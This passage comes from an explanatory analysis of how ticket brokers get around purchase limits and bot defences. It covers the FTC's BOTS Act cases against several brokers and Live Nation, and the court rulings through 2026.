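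A check designed to detect software will not catch a hired buyer who opens the page, reads the seating map and clicks on seats. These orders can still look unusual. Elite Events' overseas workers connected from countries where few fans of an American arena show live, and the FTC quotes messages about one worker whom Ticketmaster kept blocking. In February 2025 Elite Events' chief operating officer wrote that every buyer must now use a proxy because accounts were "getting busted", so Ticketmaster and its rivals were catching some of them. The FTC does not state in its complaint how many accounts were caught, or whether each was detected from a single order or from a detail it shared with other accounts.

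The same complaint gives a rough idea of what it costs to switch from software to people. Elite Events advertised that recruits could earn $400 to $600 in a good week by buying 80 to 120 tickets, or $5 a ticket. The firm allegedly made about $40 a ticket on the events where it exceeded the limit. Recruitment advertisements are a poor source for wages, and the firm actually paid commission. But if $5 is roughly right, a defence that stops only software adds about that much per ticket to a broker's costs. That might deter brokers from shows with thin margins, but it is unlikely to deter them from popular ones.

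### Quantity caps

The simplest check limits the size of an order. Ticketmaster's website has a menu that lets the buyer choose only as many tickets as the purchase limit allows, so nobody can take 300 seats at once. Without this limit, a bulk buyer would need just one account and a good place in the queue. However, the menu applies to each order separately. A stricter cap goes slightly beyond checking single purchases by adding up all the orders one account has placed for an event, but it covers only one account at a time. AXS's terms allow for something similar, warning customers that the company may total the tickets they buy in several online sessions.

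If the allegations in the complaints are accurate, a cap on order size would have stopped very few of the purchases. Elite Events bought more than 100,000 tickets in 42,000 transactions, an average of about 2.4 per transaction. Key Investment Group bought 379,776 tickets in 107,265 purchases, according to the FTC, an average of about 3.5 per purchase.

For a cap on each account, the question is whether the broker had enough accounts to stay within the limit. Multiplying the accounts by the limit gives the most tickets they could have bought without breaking it:

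| Concert | Broker | Tickets | Accounts | Tickets per account | Purchase limit | Most allowed across those accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benson Boone, Rogers, 2024 | Elite Events | 327 | 55 | 5.9 | 6 | 330 |
| Taylor Swift, Las Vegas, 2023 | Key Investment Group | 273 | 49 | 5.6 | 6 | 294 |
| Bad Bunny, May 2024 | Key Investment Group | 61 | 19 | 3.2 | 6 | 114 |
| Bruce Springsteen, New Jersey, 2023 | Key Investment Group | 1,530 | 277 | 5.5 | 4 | 1,108 |
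| Beyoncé, Kansas City, 2023 | REPS & Company | 7,624 | 1,300 | 5.9 | 4 to 8 | 5,200 to 10,400 |

With a limit of six tickets per account, Elite Events' 55 accounts could have bought 330 tickets to the Benson Boone concert in Arkansas, three more than the 327 in the complaint. Every account could therefore have obeyed the limit, in which case checking each account's purchases would have found nothing wrong. The total does not prove that they all obeyed it, since one account might have bought ten tickets and another two. But a total so close to the maximum suggests that someone was filling each account to its limit.

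The FTC also counts 327 separate transactions for that concert, which would mean that the firm bought the tickets one by one. An order for a single ticket is unremarkable, because people do go to concerts alone. Six single-ticket orders from one account are odder, since someone buying for friends would usually want seats together. If the transaction count is right, each account's order history contained a clue that was missing from both the individual orders and the ticket total. But the firm's purchases for other concerts in the complaint averaged two or three tickets an order, so the equal ticket and transaction counts may just reflect how someone compiled the figures.

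Key Investment Group's Taylor Swift tickets fit within the limit in the same way, and for the Bad Bunny concert the firm had used barely half of its accounts' combined allowance. In February 2024, after learning of the FTC's investigation, the firm wrote to Ticketmaster under a false name. It listed the 19 accounts, said it was a broker that had exceeded the six-ticket limit, and asked Ticketmaster to cancel the orders. According to the email that the FTC attached to its complaint, a support agent replied that the limit applied to each account and that purchases made with different accounts and cards were within the guidelines. This reply is weak evidence of how Ticketmaster enforced its limits, because it came from one agent and contradicted the company's written policy, and the firm may have written with a lawsuit in mind. But if the limit applied as the agent described, a broker with enough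 accounts would never reach it.

The Springsteen tickets are a counter-example. With a limit of four, 277 accounts could have bought at most 1,108 tickets, but the firm allegedly bought 1,530. A count per account should have caught at least 422 tickets over the limit, and the complaint does not explain why they were missed. Ticketmaster may have applied the limit only to each order, or it may have let the firm exceed it. The company could do much more than count by account. In an internal review that the FTC cites in its case against Ticketmaster, the company had traced 6,345 accounts and 246,407 concert tickets to five brokers, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sues Live Nation and Ticketmaster for Deceptive Pricing Tactics*. The weakness of single-action checks therefore explains the Swift and Boone purchases better than this one, where the seller apparently failed to make an easy count.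 Even a strict count would have left the firm with 1,108 tickets, or 72% of what it allegedly bought.

The Beyoncé figures are harder to interpret because Complex's *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* gives the limit as a range of four to eight tickets per customer. REPS's accounts could have stayed within a limit of six, which would have allowed them 7,800 tickets in total, but not within a limit of four.

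Some accounts in these cases seem to have bought nothing. Elite Events allegedly used 223 email accounts to get 242 tickets to a Megan Moroney concert in Bentonville, Arkansas, but completed only 109 transactions, so at least 114 of the accounts cannot have bought any. They may have only held places in the queue, which a cap on purchases does not prevent.

A cap mainly forces a determined bulk buyer to get more accounts. How much this reduces the buyer's profit depends on what accounts cost. Key Investment Group allegedly handed out flyers in Baltimore offering people $5 to open a Ticketmaster account for it and $5 to $20 each time the account received a presale code. An account with one code would then have cost $10 to $25, or about $2 to $4 a ticket at a show with a limit of six. That cost was trivial for the Taylor Swift concert, where the firm netted about $437 a ticket, but it would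 have mattered for the Springsteen show, where the firm netted less than $14. A limit of two would triple the account cost per ticket, but it would also shut out a family of four.

One airline tested the effect of tightening a cap during an attack. *When Features Gets Exploited* (2025), by Chiapponi, Fontana and colleagues at Amadeus, describes attacks on airlines whose reservation sites the company manages. These airlines let customers hold seats for 30 minutes to several hours before paying. In May 2022 attackers began reserving large numbers of seats on one flight without buying them, and renewed each reservation when it expired. Most genuine bookings are for one or two passengers, so a sudden rise in bookings for six stood out, even among all the airline's flights. The attackers had avoided the largest group size the airline allowed, possibly because they expected it to set off an alarm.

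Amadeus capped bookings at four passengers. Bookings for four promptly rose, and the targeted flight kept receiving many of them. Some of the increase came from genuine groups adjusting to the new rule. The cap barely hindered the attackers, because holding 120 seats takes 30 bookings of four instead of 20 bookings of six, and software can make the ten extra bookings with little effort. Later attacks used small bookings from the start, which made them harder to tell from normal ones.

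This is one incident, reported by the company that was fighting it, and the paper does not give the number of seats the attackers held. Holding seats was also unusually easy for them because they paid nothing. A ticket broker has to pay for every seat and find a working card for every account, so a lower cap should slow a broker more than it slowed these attackers.

### CAPTCHAs and session behaviour

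A CAPTCHA tests whether a visitor can solve a puzzle at that moment. It keeps out the simplest bots, which can't, but it doesn't show how many other orders the same buyer has placed. A hired ticket buyer solves the puzzle just as a fan does, and may be quicker after doing dozens a day. When people buy by hand, a CAPTCHA at best stops fans and brokers' workers at the same rate. Chiapponi and colleagues still recommend CAPTCHAs at critical steps because solving them makes automated attacks more expensive, though they also burden everyone else.

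Sites can also look at how a visitor behaves during a session, using their logs to measure things like the number of requests, the pages visited and the time between clicks. This works well against software that copies a whole catalogue, because no human shopper opens thousands of pages in an afternoon. But holding or buying a few seats takes only a handful of requests, so the numbers for each session look normal. Researchers have also built bots that vary the time between their requests as people do. Mouse movements seem a more promising way to tell bots from people, but Chiapponi and colleagues knew of no study that had tried them on bots that hold seats.

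A better test for telling humans from bots still wouldn't catch a broker who employs humans. An Elite Events worker's session might differ from a casual fan's because the worker had a link to the right page and instructions on which section to buy. But a devoted fan who studied the seating map the night before would behave in much the same way, and few sellers would want to turn that fan away.

Some direct evidence indicates that sessions are easier to judge in relation to one another. *Non-Intrusive Graph-Based Bot Detection for E-Commerce Using Inductive Graph Neural Networks (2026)* compares two kinds of model for finding bots in a shop's server logs. One uses only measurements of each session. The other also takes account of other sessions that visited the same pages, using a network that links sessions to pages. The second kind did better, which fits the argument above because the network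 contained useful information that no single session had. The experiment concerned bots that imitate human browsing, and does not show that the method would find a broker's employees.

### Browser fingerprints

A seller can use a browser fingerprint in two ways. It can compare fingerprints from different sessions to recognise a returning device. This is a form of linkage, which means any method of establishing that several accounts or actions belong to one person or organisation. The seller can also use a fingerprint for a single-action check, examining it on its own for signs of a bot, such as traces of browser automation tools or a combination of settings that no real device would have.

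Bot detection catches many bots. *Detecting Bot Detection (2026)* collects several earlier measurements. In one evaluation of commercial anti-bot services, more than 75% of the protected sites blocked basic bots, but bots using less common browsers, such as Safari and mobile Chrome, got past as many as 82% of the sites. Another team set up a test site, invited traffic from 20 bot services and found that 45% to 53% of it escaped detection. The team then added a method for detecting contradictions within a fingerprint, which cut evasion by 45% to 48%. If that is a proportional reduction, about a quarter of the bot traffic would still have got through.

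These figures are the closest available thing to a detection rate for single-action checks, but they leave out most of what a ticket seller needs to know. They count bot visits, so they don't show how many tickets a bot could buy once it gets past a check. They also cover only automated traffic. A hired person using an ordinary laptop has an ordinary fingerprint, which may contain nothing to detect.

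Attackers can also change a fingerprint once it stops working. After the cap on group sizes failed, Amadeus studied the fraudulent reservation requests and wrote rules to block their fingerprints. The attackers changed their fingerprints within an average of 5.3 hours of each new rule, and did not stop until two days before the flight left. The paper suggests that they were probably using artificial intelligence to adapt. That is possible, but a person who checked the bookings every few hours could have kept up the same pace.

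Five hours would be plenty in a concert sale, where the best seats may be gone in minutes. But a rule only helps there if the seller has it ready before the sale begins, and Amadeus wrote its rules by studying an attack already under way. Bot developers can also prepare between sales. *Inside a Sneaker Bot Business*, by DataDome, another seller of bot defences, describes a firm with about 175 users whose web traffic DataDome had permission to study. Over three weeks, addresses belonging to the firm's developers sent about 1,700 requests to three sneaker sites and apps that DataDome protects. DataDome identified about 400 as bot traffic. It concluded that the developers were testing their software, because there were no limited releases at the time and the shoes had little resale value. These figures don't mean that DataDome detected only 24% of the bot requests, because the developers may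 have made many of the other requests by hand.

Some of the attacks that Amadeus saw later did not set off its bot detection. In December 2024 it noticed an unusually large number of held seats on another airline. The passengers' names contained occasional spelling mistakes, which suggested that a person was typing them in, and the bookings came from a wide range of IP addresses. The repeated use of the same few names in different orders exposed the scheme. In an attack two months earlier, the first passenger's name had stayed the same across bookings while the date of birth changed.

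Other attackers had filled in the form with random letters, which raise suspicion even in a single booking. A plausible name and date of birth raise no suspicion until the seller compares the name with those on other bookings.

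## What the law forbids: the bot, the evasion or the quantity

A broker who ends up with 400 tickets to a show with a four-ticket limit has got past the seller's controls, usually by using software or a hired crew. A legislature could outlaw the bot, the evasion or the quantity. Other fans lose out because of the quantity, but most statutes target the bot or the evasion and leave artists and sellers to set ticket limits.

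### Anti-hacking law and New York's ban

In 2010 the United States had no federal statute on bulk ticket buying. That year, federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged four men behind the broker Wiseguy Tickets with wire fraud and with violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against hacking. Wiseguy's software solved CAPTCHAs and posed as thousands of separate customers. According to the indictment, the firm bought more than a million tickets and made over $25 million.

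The anti-hacking law punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they were given. It covers someone who steals a password, but a ticket seller's website is open to anybody with a bank card. Prosecutors argued that Wiseguy lacked authorisation because it had defeated the site's defences and broken its terms. Civil-liberties groups objected that this reasoning would make an ordinary breach of a website's terms a federal crime. The judge let the case go ahead, and three of the men pleaded guilty and received probation. Because of the pleas, no appeal court decided whether buying tickets this way was hacking.

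Later rulings have made the theory harder to use. Live Nation's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed in the FTC's case against the company, relies on two of them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are closed to them, so breaking a policy on how to use the computer is not enough. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that breaking a website's terms of use does not create liability by itself. These rulings would probably protect a broker who only exceeded a ticket limit, but might not protect one whose software beat a CAPTCHA.

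New York took a more direct approach in 2010 and banned ticket-buying software. The law covers software, running alone or with a person's help, that gets past a seller's security measures or its controls on the number of tickets. Despite the ban, a broker's bot bought the U2 tickets for Madison Square Garden in 2014. In 2016 the state made violations a crime and extended the ban to people who knowingly resell tickets bought with such software.

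A ban on software also doesn't cover people who fill in the orders by hand, even if there are fifty of them at fifty laptops. If they use a tool such as a multi-session browser, a prosecutor could argue that it counts as software that bypasses a control, but that argument gets weaker as the tools get more ordinary.

### The BOTS Act, clause by clause

Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act, unanimously in 2016. It has two main clauses.

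Clause (A) makes it unlawful to circumvent a security measure, access control system or other technological control on a website if the ticket seller uses that control to enforce a posted purchase limit or to protect "posted online ticket purchasing order rules". The quoted phrase could refer either to the queue or to the rules for placing an order.

Clause (A) sets no ticket limit of its own, and a large purchase is neither necessary for an offence nor enough to prove one. If the artist posts no limit and the seller posts no other rules, one firm can buy every seat in the arena without breaking the clause. The same may be true if the seller posts a limit but has nothing on its website to enforce it, since the buyer then has no control to get around. But a fan who uses a bot to jump the queue may well break the law, even by buying only two tickets and staying within the limit.

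Clause (B) forbids selling, or offering to sell, a ticket obtained by breaking clause (A), but only if the seller took part directly in the circumvention, had the ability to control it, or knew or should have known that the ticket was obtained that way. The government needs to prove only one of these conditions.

The Act also covers only events at venues that hold more than 200 people, and it exempts people who use software to investigate violations or to study weaknesses in a seller's defences. The FTC and the states can enforce the Act, but fans who missed out and ticket sellers cannot sue under it. Live Nation argues that a state cannot sue a company under the Act while the FTC is suing that company over the same violation. The FTC can seek a civil penalty for each violation if the violator knew the conduct was unlawful or the circumstances made that plain.

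In the Wiseguy case, prosecutors had to present a limit on ticket sales as a limit on access to a computer. Under clause (A) of the BOTS Act, they no longer have to. The government can admit that the broker was allowed on the site and still object to what the broker did there. But it must identify a control and show that someone got around it, and most of the disputes described below are about that requirement.

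### Britain, the European Union and two American bills

Britain's Breaching of Limits on Ticket Sales Regulations 2018 make it an offence to use software designed to help complete any part of a ticket purchase if the user intends to exceed the seller's limit so that somebody makes money. The punishment is a fine, which has no upper limit in England and Wales.

A British prosecutor doesn't have to show that the software got around a seller's controls. If a seller posts a limit of four tickets but makes no effort to enforce it, a broker who uses a bot to buy 400 commits the British offence but may not have broken clause (A) of the BOTS Act. A broker who instead hires people to get around a seller's controls by hand breaks clause (A), but in Britain there may be no software on which to base a charge.

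British prosecutors have had more effect with general fraud law. In 2020 a jury in Leeds convicted two resellers, Peter Hunter and David Smith, who had used bots and many names and addresses to buy tickets, mostly before the 2018 regulations existed. Hunter was sentenced to four years in prison and Smith to two and a half. Fraud was easier to fit to the facts than hacking had been in New Jersey, because the resellers had deceived ticket sellers about who was buying. Fraud law would be less useful against a broker who told no lies and persuaded real people to buy in their own names.

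Under an amendment that has applied since May 2022, the European Union's directive on unfair commercial practices forbids traders to resell event tickets to consumers if they used automated means to get around a purchase limit or any other rule when buying them. Member states must treat such resale as unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator need not show that it misled anybody. But the ban applies only to businesses, and only if they acquired the tickets this way themselves. A broker that bought tickets from a bot operator could argue that it had not evaded any rule. The American clause (B) would cover that broker if it should have known where the tickets came from.

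None of these laws covers limited-edition sneakers, games consoles or toys. The proposed Stopping Grinch Bots Act would extend the BOTS Act's approach to products in general. It would forbid people to get around the controls that online shops use to enforce purchase limits or manage stock, and to sell what they obtain that way. Members of Congress introduced it in 2018, 2019 and 2021, and each of those versions lapsed at the end of its Congress. The FTC's suits since then all concern event tickets.

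The bill would help against a reseller like the one in F5's study, which had thousands of false accounts. It would also apply to someone who uses a bot to buy one pair to wear, if the bot gets around a control that manages the queue. A statute that prohibits evasion cannot easily distinguish between these two buyers, though an agency with few lawyers would presumably pursue only the reseller.

Another bill, the MAIN Event Ticketing Act, would require ticket sellers to report to the FTC when buyers get past their controls. The BOTS Act does not require sellers to tell anyone about a violation, though they usually learn of it long before the government does, so a reporting requirement could matter more than a further prohibition. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ben Ray Luján introduced the bill in 2023, and that version lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

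| Law or bill | What it makes the offence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as used in 2010 | Entering a computer without authorisation | Buyers who only break a website's terms |
| New York's ban, 2010 | Using software that bypasses a seller's controls to buy tickets | Hired people with ordinary browsers |
| BOTS Act, 2016 | Circumventing a control that enforces posted rules; reselling the tickets with some connection to the violation | Sales with no posted rule or no control; all goods except tickets |
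| UK regulations, 2018 | Using purchasing software, for gain, with intent to exceed the limit | Buying by hand |
| EU rule, applied from 2022 | A trader's resale of tickets it acquired by automated means that got around a rule | The purchase itself; buying by hand; private sellers |
| Stopping Grinch Bots Act, proposed | Circumventing an online shop's controls on purchases, and reselling the goods | Sales with no control to circumvent |

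The most direct statute would forbid anyone to acquire more than the posted limit by any means, and would count every ticket bought on that person's behalf. It would cover the hired crew without any argument about controls. But a court would have to decide when one person buys for another, which is difficult if the broker has only let people know that it pays well. The government would still have to prove that fifty accounts were used to buy for one firm. Banning evasion appeals to lawmakers partly because false names and masked addresses are easier to recognise as wrong than a large purchase is, and because a school that openly books sixty seats would not break such a law.

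### Eight years, then a run of cases

The FTC barely used the BOTS Act at first. In January 2021 it announced settlements with the three New York brokers and the people who ran them. AJC counts these as a single instance of enforcement before 2025 because they were announced on the same day. The penalties totaled about $31 million, but the FTC suspended all but about $3.7 million because the brokers could not pay. The cases were about the use of bots, although the FTC also accused the brokers of using false accounts and masked addresses to conceal themselves.

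An executive order in March 2025 told the FTC to "rigorously enforce" the Act and to encourage state authorities to do the same, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). Bloomberg Government's *FTC Scrutinizes Ticketmaster Efforts to Stop Resale Bots* adds that the order required a report on compliance by the end of September. The FTC sued Key Investment Group in August 2025, and the agency's chairman cited the order in the announcement. It sued Live Nation and Ticketmaster in September. The cases against Elite Events and REPS & Company followed in July and October 2026. An executive order can change an agency's priorities but not the statute, so the brokers' lawyers have been able to argue that the FTC is reading things into the Act that Congress never put there.

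The FTC alleges that Key Investment Group spent nearly $57 million on tickets in just over a year and resold some of them for about $64 million. Its methods included thousands of virtual card numbers and hundreds of SIM cards. It kept the SIM cards in SIM boxes, devices that hold many at once, to receive the codes that Ticketmaster texts to buyers' phones. This fits clause (A) well, because the texted code is a website control that Ticketmaster uses to tell accounts apart, and the SIM boxes get around it by receiving codes for hundreds of phone numbers.

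The Elite Events settlement shows how little a broker may end up paying. The order imposes more than $10.7 million in civil penalties on the firm and its two owners but, according to the FTC, suspends all except $300,000 because they cannot pay. They will owe the full amount if they lied about their finances. The full penalty is about three times the profit the firm allegedly made on events where it exceeded the limit, but the payable part is less than a tenth of that profit, or about $3.45 a ticket. Elite Events has to pay under 3% of its penalty, compared with about 12% for the brokers in the 2021 settlements.

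A broker deciding whether to copy Elite Events would also have to consider the rest of the order, which probably matters more than the money. The firm and its owners may not use multiple accounts, multiple IP addresses or multi-session browsers to get around purchase limits. They also may not pay for a ticket online with a card or account in anyone's name but the two owners'. None of the prohibitions the FTC lists caps the number of tickets they may hold. However, the rule about cards comes close, because it leaves one of two names on every online purchase, and a ticket seller can easily count those purchases. Sellers have been unable to do this for buyers in general.

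The government's case against REPS is the largest by far. It is a civil suit, like the others, so nobody faces prison. The allegations about how REPS handled blocked purchases may be more useful to the government than the total number of tickets. When a ticket seller blocked a purchase, REPS's workers allegedly made small changes to the name or address and tried again, ConsumerAffairs reports. The company kept a guide to such problems called the "Error Bible", according to Complex. If the government can prove this, it will have shown that the seller had a working control and that the firm deliberately got past it. Clause (A) requires little else, and none of it depends on how many tickets REPS bought.

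The government also seems to be using the quantity as evidence of evasion. ConsumerAffairs describes the 83,500 events in the complaint as those for which REPS bought more than eight tickets, and eight is a common maximum. The inference is reasonable for most shows, but buying nine or ten tickets is not evidence of evasion when the limit is ten or there is no limit. REPS's average was so far above eight that these borderline cases are unlikely to make much difference overall.

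### The ruling that the Act covers "any person"

Key Investment Group did not settle. It asked the court in Maryland to dismiss the FTC's case and filed its own suit to stop it. According to The Daily Record (2026), the firm argued that the litigation "threatens to dismantle the secondary ticket market for live events". Its main point was that the law is called the BOTS Act and the firm did not use bots.

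Chief Judge George L. Russell III refused to dismiss the case in April 2026. The *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2026) sets out the firm's arguments one by one.

The firm argued that the Act was at best ambiguous about people who do not use bots, so the court should consider what Congress intended. A 2016 Senate committee report, which Live Nation quotes in its own case, gave this argument some support. It described the problem as scalpers "who use software" to get around sellers' safeguards. Judge Russell found no ambiguity, because the statute applies to "any person" who circumvents a security measure and the word "bot" does not appear in it. A title or an acronym cannot narrow the words that Congress enacted. He added that people working together by hand could cause the same harm as a bot.

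Senators Blackburn, who drafted the Act, and Luján, who supported it, also sent the court a brief saying that neither had thought the Act was confined to bots. Two legislators' recollections after nine years are weak evidence of what Congress as a whole meant, and the firm could fairly have objected to them. But the ruling would stand without the brief, since the judge said that he did not need the legislative history.

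Key Investment Group next argued that it had circumvented nothing, because Ticketmaster knew about its conduct and approved. The judge replied that the Act's application "does not depend on how vigorously a ticket issuer enforces its policies". He left for a later stage the question of whether Ticketmaster had encouraged the firm, which depended on evidence, and the arguments about the firm's SIM cards, IP addresses and multiple accounts.

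The firm also argued that the Act was unconstitutionally vague because anyone who does not use bots could not know what it forbids. The court answered that an ordinary person can understand a ban on circumventing a ticket seller's security measures. The firm also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims powers of great economic or political importance. The judge found that ticket resale was not comparable in importance to the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans, where the Supreme Court had applied the doctrine.

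Finally, the firm said it could not owe civil penalties, because a broker without bots could not have known that the Act applied to it. The judge rejected this, again because the Act covers "any person". The FTC has more specific evidence about what the firm knew. Taylor Kurth, one of the firm's executives, had signed a consent decree with Washington State in 2018 over the use of software to evade Ticketmaster's controls, and the FTC alleges that ticket sellers had warned the firm about the Act. The decree was about software, so it does not prove that Kurth knew the law also covered manual buying, but it makes it hard to believe that the firm had never thought about the question.

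The opinion appears to confuse transactions with tickets. It says the firm bought more than 107,265 tickets, but in the FTC's account that was the number of transactions, and the firm bought 379,776 tickets. The apparent error would be serious under a law that punished quantity, but it didn't affect this ruling because the judge only had to decide whether the FTC had described an evasion.

The judge was clearly right on the text, because it is hard to read "any person" as "any person with a bot". The firm's reading would also have let every broker escape the law by using people instead of bots. But he was deciding only a motion to dismiss, so he took the FTC's allegations as true and asked whether they would amount to a violation. He noted that the FTC might still fail to prove its case. The ruling also leaves open which of the firm's methods count as circumvention. A SIM box very likely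 does, but it is less clear that fifty genuine accounts do if each passed every check without deception and the only irregularity was that they were all used under the same instruction.

The firm's own suit is also still pending. The same court rejected the FTC's claim of sovereign immunity, the rule that people generally cannot sue the government without its consent (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Must Face Ticketers' Challenge To Its BOTS Act Case*). That ruling decided only whether the suit could proceed.

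### Does the Act bind the ticket seller?

In September 2025 the FTC and seven states accused Ticketmaster of breaking the BOTS Act. In every other case under the Act, the FTC has treated Ticketmaster as the company whose controls the broker got around. Under clause (B), the FTC argues that Ticketmaster sold tickets on its resale site while knowing, or having reason to know, that brokers had obtained them by circumventing its controls. The FTC also accuses the company of deceiving customers, partly by advertising strict limits that it let brokers exceed. That claim rests on the general ban on deceptive practices, so it could succeed even if the BOTS Act claim failed.

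Live Nation argues most broadly that the Act was written to protect ticket sellers from scalpers, and that nobody had ever enforced it against a ticket seller. The history supports the company, but clause (B) applies to anyone who sells a ticket acquired in violation of the Act, with no exception for the business that first sold it. The company's narrower arguments, about the individual words of the clause, are harder to answer.

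Ticketmaster argues that it does not "sell" resale tickets, because the broker owns and sells the ticket and Ticketmaster only provides the marketplace. Courts have said much the same of StubHub, eBay and Amazon under other laws. The FTC's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) replies that those cases depended on buyers knowing they were dealing with a third party. On Ticketmaster, a fan pays the company, sees no other seller's name and receives a reissued ticket. The FTC also argues that if only the broker could be a seller, the conditions in clause (B) would be nearly redundant, since a broker always takes part in its own purchases and knows about them.

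This part of the FTC's case looks strong, mainly because of how Ticketmaster handles the sale and less because of the dictionary definition of "sell". A company that only displayed listings and passed the buyer on to the broker would have a much better defence. The FTC also points out that in July 2025 Live Nation publicly urged it to enforce clause (B) against rival resale sites that ignored signs of unlawful buying. That is embarrassing for the company but doesn't affect what "sell" means. It may matter more if the case reaches penalties, where the FTC must show what the company knew about the law.

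Live Nation also argues that a purchase limit is only a rule, and that the Act forbids circumventing the technology that enforces it. It compares the Act to anti-hacking law, saying that exceeding a ticket limit is not circumvention, just as breaking a website's terms is not hacking. The distinction is sound, because clause (A) mentions limits and controls separately. The FTC responds that the controls include the codes, the IP checks and the menu on the purchase page, which stops at the limit. It argues that scalpers could not have exceeded the limit without getting around that menu.

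A lot depends on whether the court accepts the menu as a control that a buyer can get around. Each of a broker's accounts uses the menu as designed, choosing six tickets from a list that ends at six. If placing a second order from a second account counts as getting around it, then almost any way of exceeding a posted limit online is a violation, and a law against evasion becomes very nearly a law against quantity. It would cover the broker with fifty honest recruits, as well as a parent who uses both parents' accounts to buy eight seats for a family reunion. If the menu does not count, the FTC has to show in each case that the buyer defeated a more sophisticated check, which is easy when the broker used SIM boxes but hard when the recruits had nothing to hide.

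Live Nation also argues that if Ticketmaster allowed brokers to exceed the limits, as the FTC's complaint says, then the brokers had permission and did not circumvent anything. The FTC answers that the Act protects *posted* limits, so an unposted exception for brokers does not matter. It adds that Congress knows how to write a law that depends on permission. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to break the digital locks on copyrighted works, defines circumvention as acting without the copyright owner's authority, but the BOTS Act has no such wording.

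Key Investment Group made nearly the same argument in Maryland. The broker says it circumvented nothing because Ticketmaster let it buy, and Ticketmaster says that, for the same reason, it sold no tainted tickets. If courts accepted both arguments, a seller and a broker could agree to ignore a posted limit without either violating the Act, even though the limit was meant to benefit fans, who had not agreed to waive it. Judge Russell's ruling goes some way towards preventing this, and the FTC immediately sent it to the court in Los Angeles. Live Nation replied that the ruling helped the company because it concerned clause (A) and described Ticketmaster as the party whose measures the broker had bypassed, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Live Nation says court ruling against ticket broker supports the company's bid*. The ruling does not settle what "sell" means or what Ticketmaster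 knew, but it weakens the company's argument about permission.

The argument most relevant to aggregate harm is Live Nation's complaint that the FTC alleges "aggregate violations" without identifying one ticket that a broker obtained by circumvention and Ticketmaster then resold. Clause (B) does refer to "any event ticket" obtained unlawfully, and in other fields courts have required proof that a website knew about particular unlawful listings, not just that many existed. The FTC replies that those decisions came after the parties had exchanged evidence, and that a complaint need not list every ticket.

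Suppose a broker holds 1,000 tickets to a show with a limit of six. At least 994 are over the limit, but nobody could tell from a single ticket whether it was one of the permitted six. If each sale of an over-limit ticket needs its own proof, nobody could prove that a reseller had sold one until it had sold seven. This problem doesn't arise if the broker used masked addresses or false accounts for every order, because then all 1,000 tickets were obtained through evasion, including the first six. That gives the FTC a good reason to concentrate on how brokers bought the tickets, even though people care because of how many they bought.

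To prove knowledge, the FTC relies on Ticketmaster's own records of brokers' accounts and on TradeDesk, software the company gives brokers to manage tickets from several accounts together. The FTC can also argue for liability without proving knowledge, because clause (B) makes a seller liable if it had the ability to control the violation. Live Nation's motion does not dispute that Ticketmaster could have stopped the brokers. Taken literally, this test could make a ticket seller liable for resale tickets bought through any evasion that a better defence would have prevented. A court may well hesitate to go that far, since no defence is complete and the company would be liable whenever brokers found a way around it.

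Live Nation also complains in its answer to the suit that a ticket company with no purchase limits or defences could not violate the Act, because there would be nothing to circumvent. *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act* (Houghton, 2026) summarises its further argument that if companies with defences are liable whenever a broker gets past them, they will have a reason to drop those defences or close their resale sites. The first point is correct, because Congress chose not to set a limit itself. The prediction is less convincing. Artists usually choose the limits, and a seller that wants to sell their tickets would have to explain to them why it refused to enforce those limits. The seller could also avoid liability under clause (B) without closing its whole resale site, by declining to resell tickets from accounts it already suspects.

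Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong issued a tentative decision against Live Nation in February 2026. At a hearing that month, the company again raised the complaint's lack of individual tickets, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Live Nation Entertainment, Inc. et al*. On 28 September she issued her final refusal to dismiss the case, finding it plausible that Ticketmaster had failed to enforce its own policies, according to Atkins. As in Maryland, the ruling decides only that the claims may go forward. Live Nation must now hand over internal data and correspondence (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*), which may identify the individual tickets missing from the complaint.

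Live Nation answered the complaint in October with sixteen defences, including that any harm was caused by independent scalpers, and cut them to twelve in an amended answer. On 19 November the FTC and the states asked the judge to strike out ten of the twelve. *FTC Says Live Nation Can't Duck Suit By Blaming Scalpers* (Bolado, 2026) reports their position that the companies cannot escape the suit by blaming unnamed brokers and bot operators. The judge has not yet ruled. The FTC wants a trial in April 2028 and Live Nation wants one in October 2028, according to *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026). By then the BOTS Act will be more than eleven years old, and courts may still not have decided after a trial what it means to circumvent a purchase limit.

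## Counting what one person does across accounts

A ticket seller doesn't have to wait for the courts before it enforces its purchase limit, but it does have to know how many tickets each buyer has bought in total. Adding up one person's purchases is the simplest kind of aggregate monitoring, which means any defence that decides from many actions taken together, across time, accounts or users. Anyone who sets up such a count has to make five decisions:

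1. Whose actions to add together. A seller could total the tickets bought by one person, one household or one company, including everyone the company pays to buy.
2. How to link accounts. The seller has to decide what evidence shows that two accounts have the same owner, such as a shared card, phone or address.
3. Over what period to count. This could be one concert, a whole tour or a year of events.
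4. Where to set the threshold.
5. What to do when somebody crosses it. The seller could refuse the order, cancel earlier ones, ask for an explanation or just make a note.

These decisions depend on one another. According to the FTC, Ticketmaster considered limiting purchases from any one IP address in 2019 to four times the event's ticket limit. A household or an office building can share an address, so it is weak evidence of a single buyer, and the high threshold allowed for that. At a show with a limit of eight, the rule would have allowed 32 tickets per address. But Elite Events allegedly gave one worker 20 proxy addresses, enough for 640 tickets under that rule. A seller that plans to cancel orders also needs better evidence than one that only emails buyers to ask who the tickets are for.

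### Why one buyer can pass as many

Accounts are hard to link when their owner doesn't want them linked. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) asked when a computer can verify, from messages alone, that two other computers have different owners. He was writing about networks that store copies of a file on several machines so that no single owner can destroy it. This protection fails if one person secretly runs all the machines. He called it a Sybil attack when one party forges several identities.

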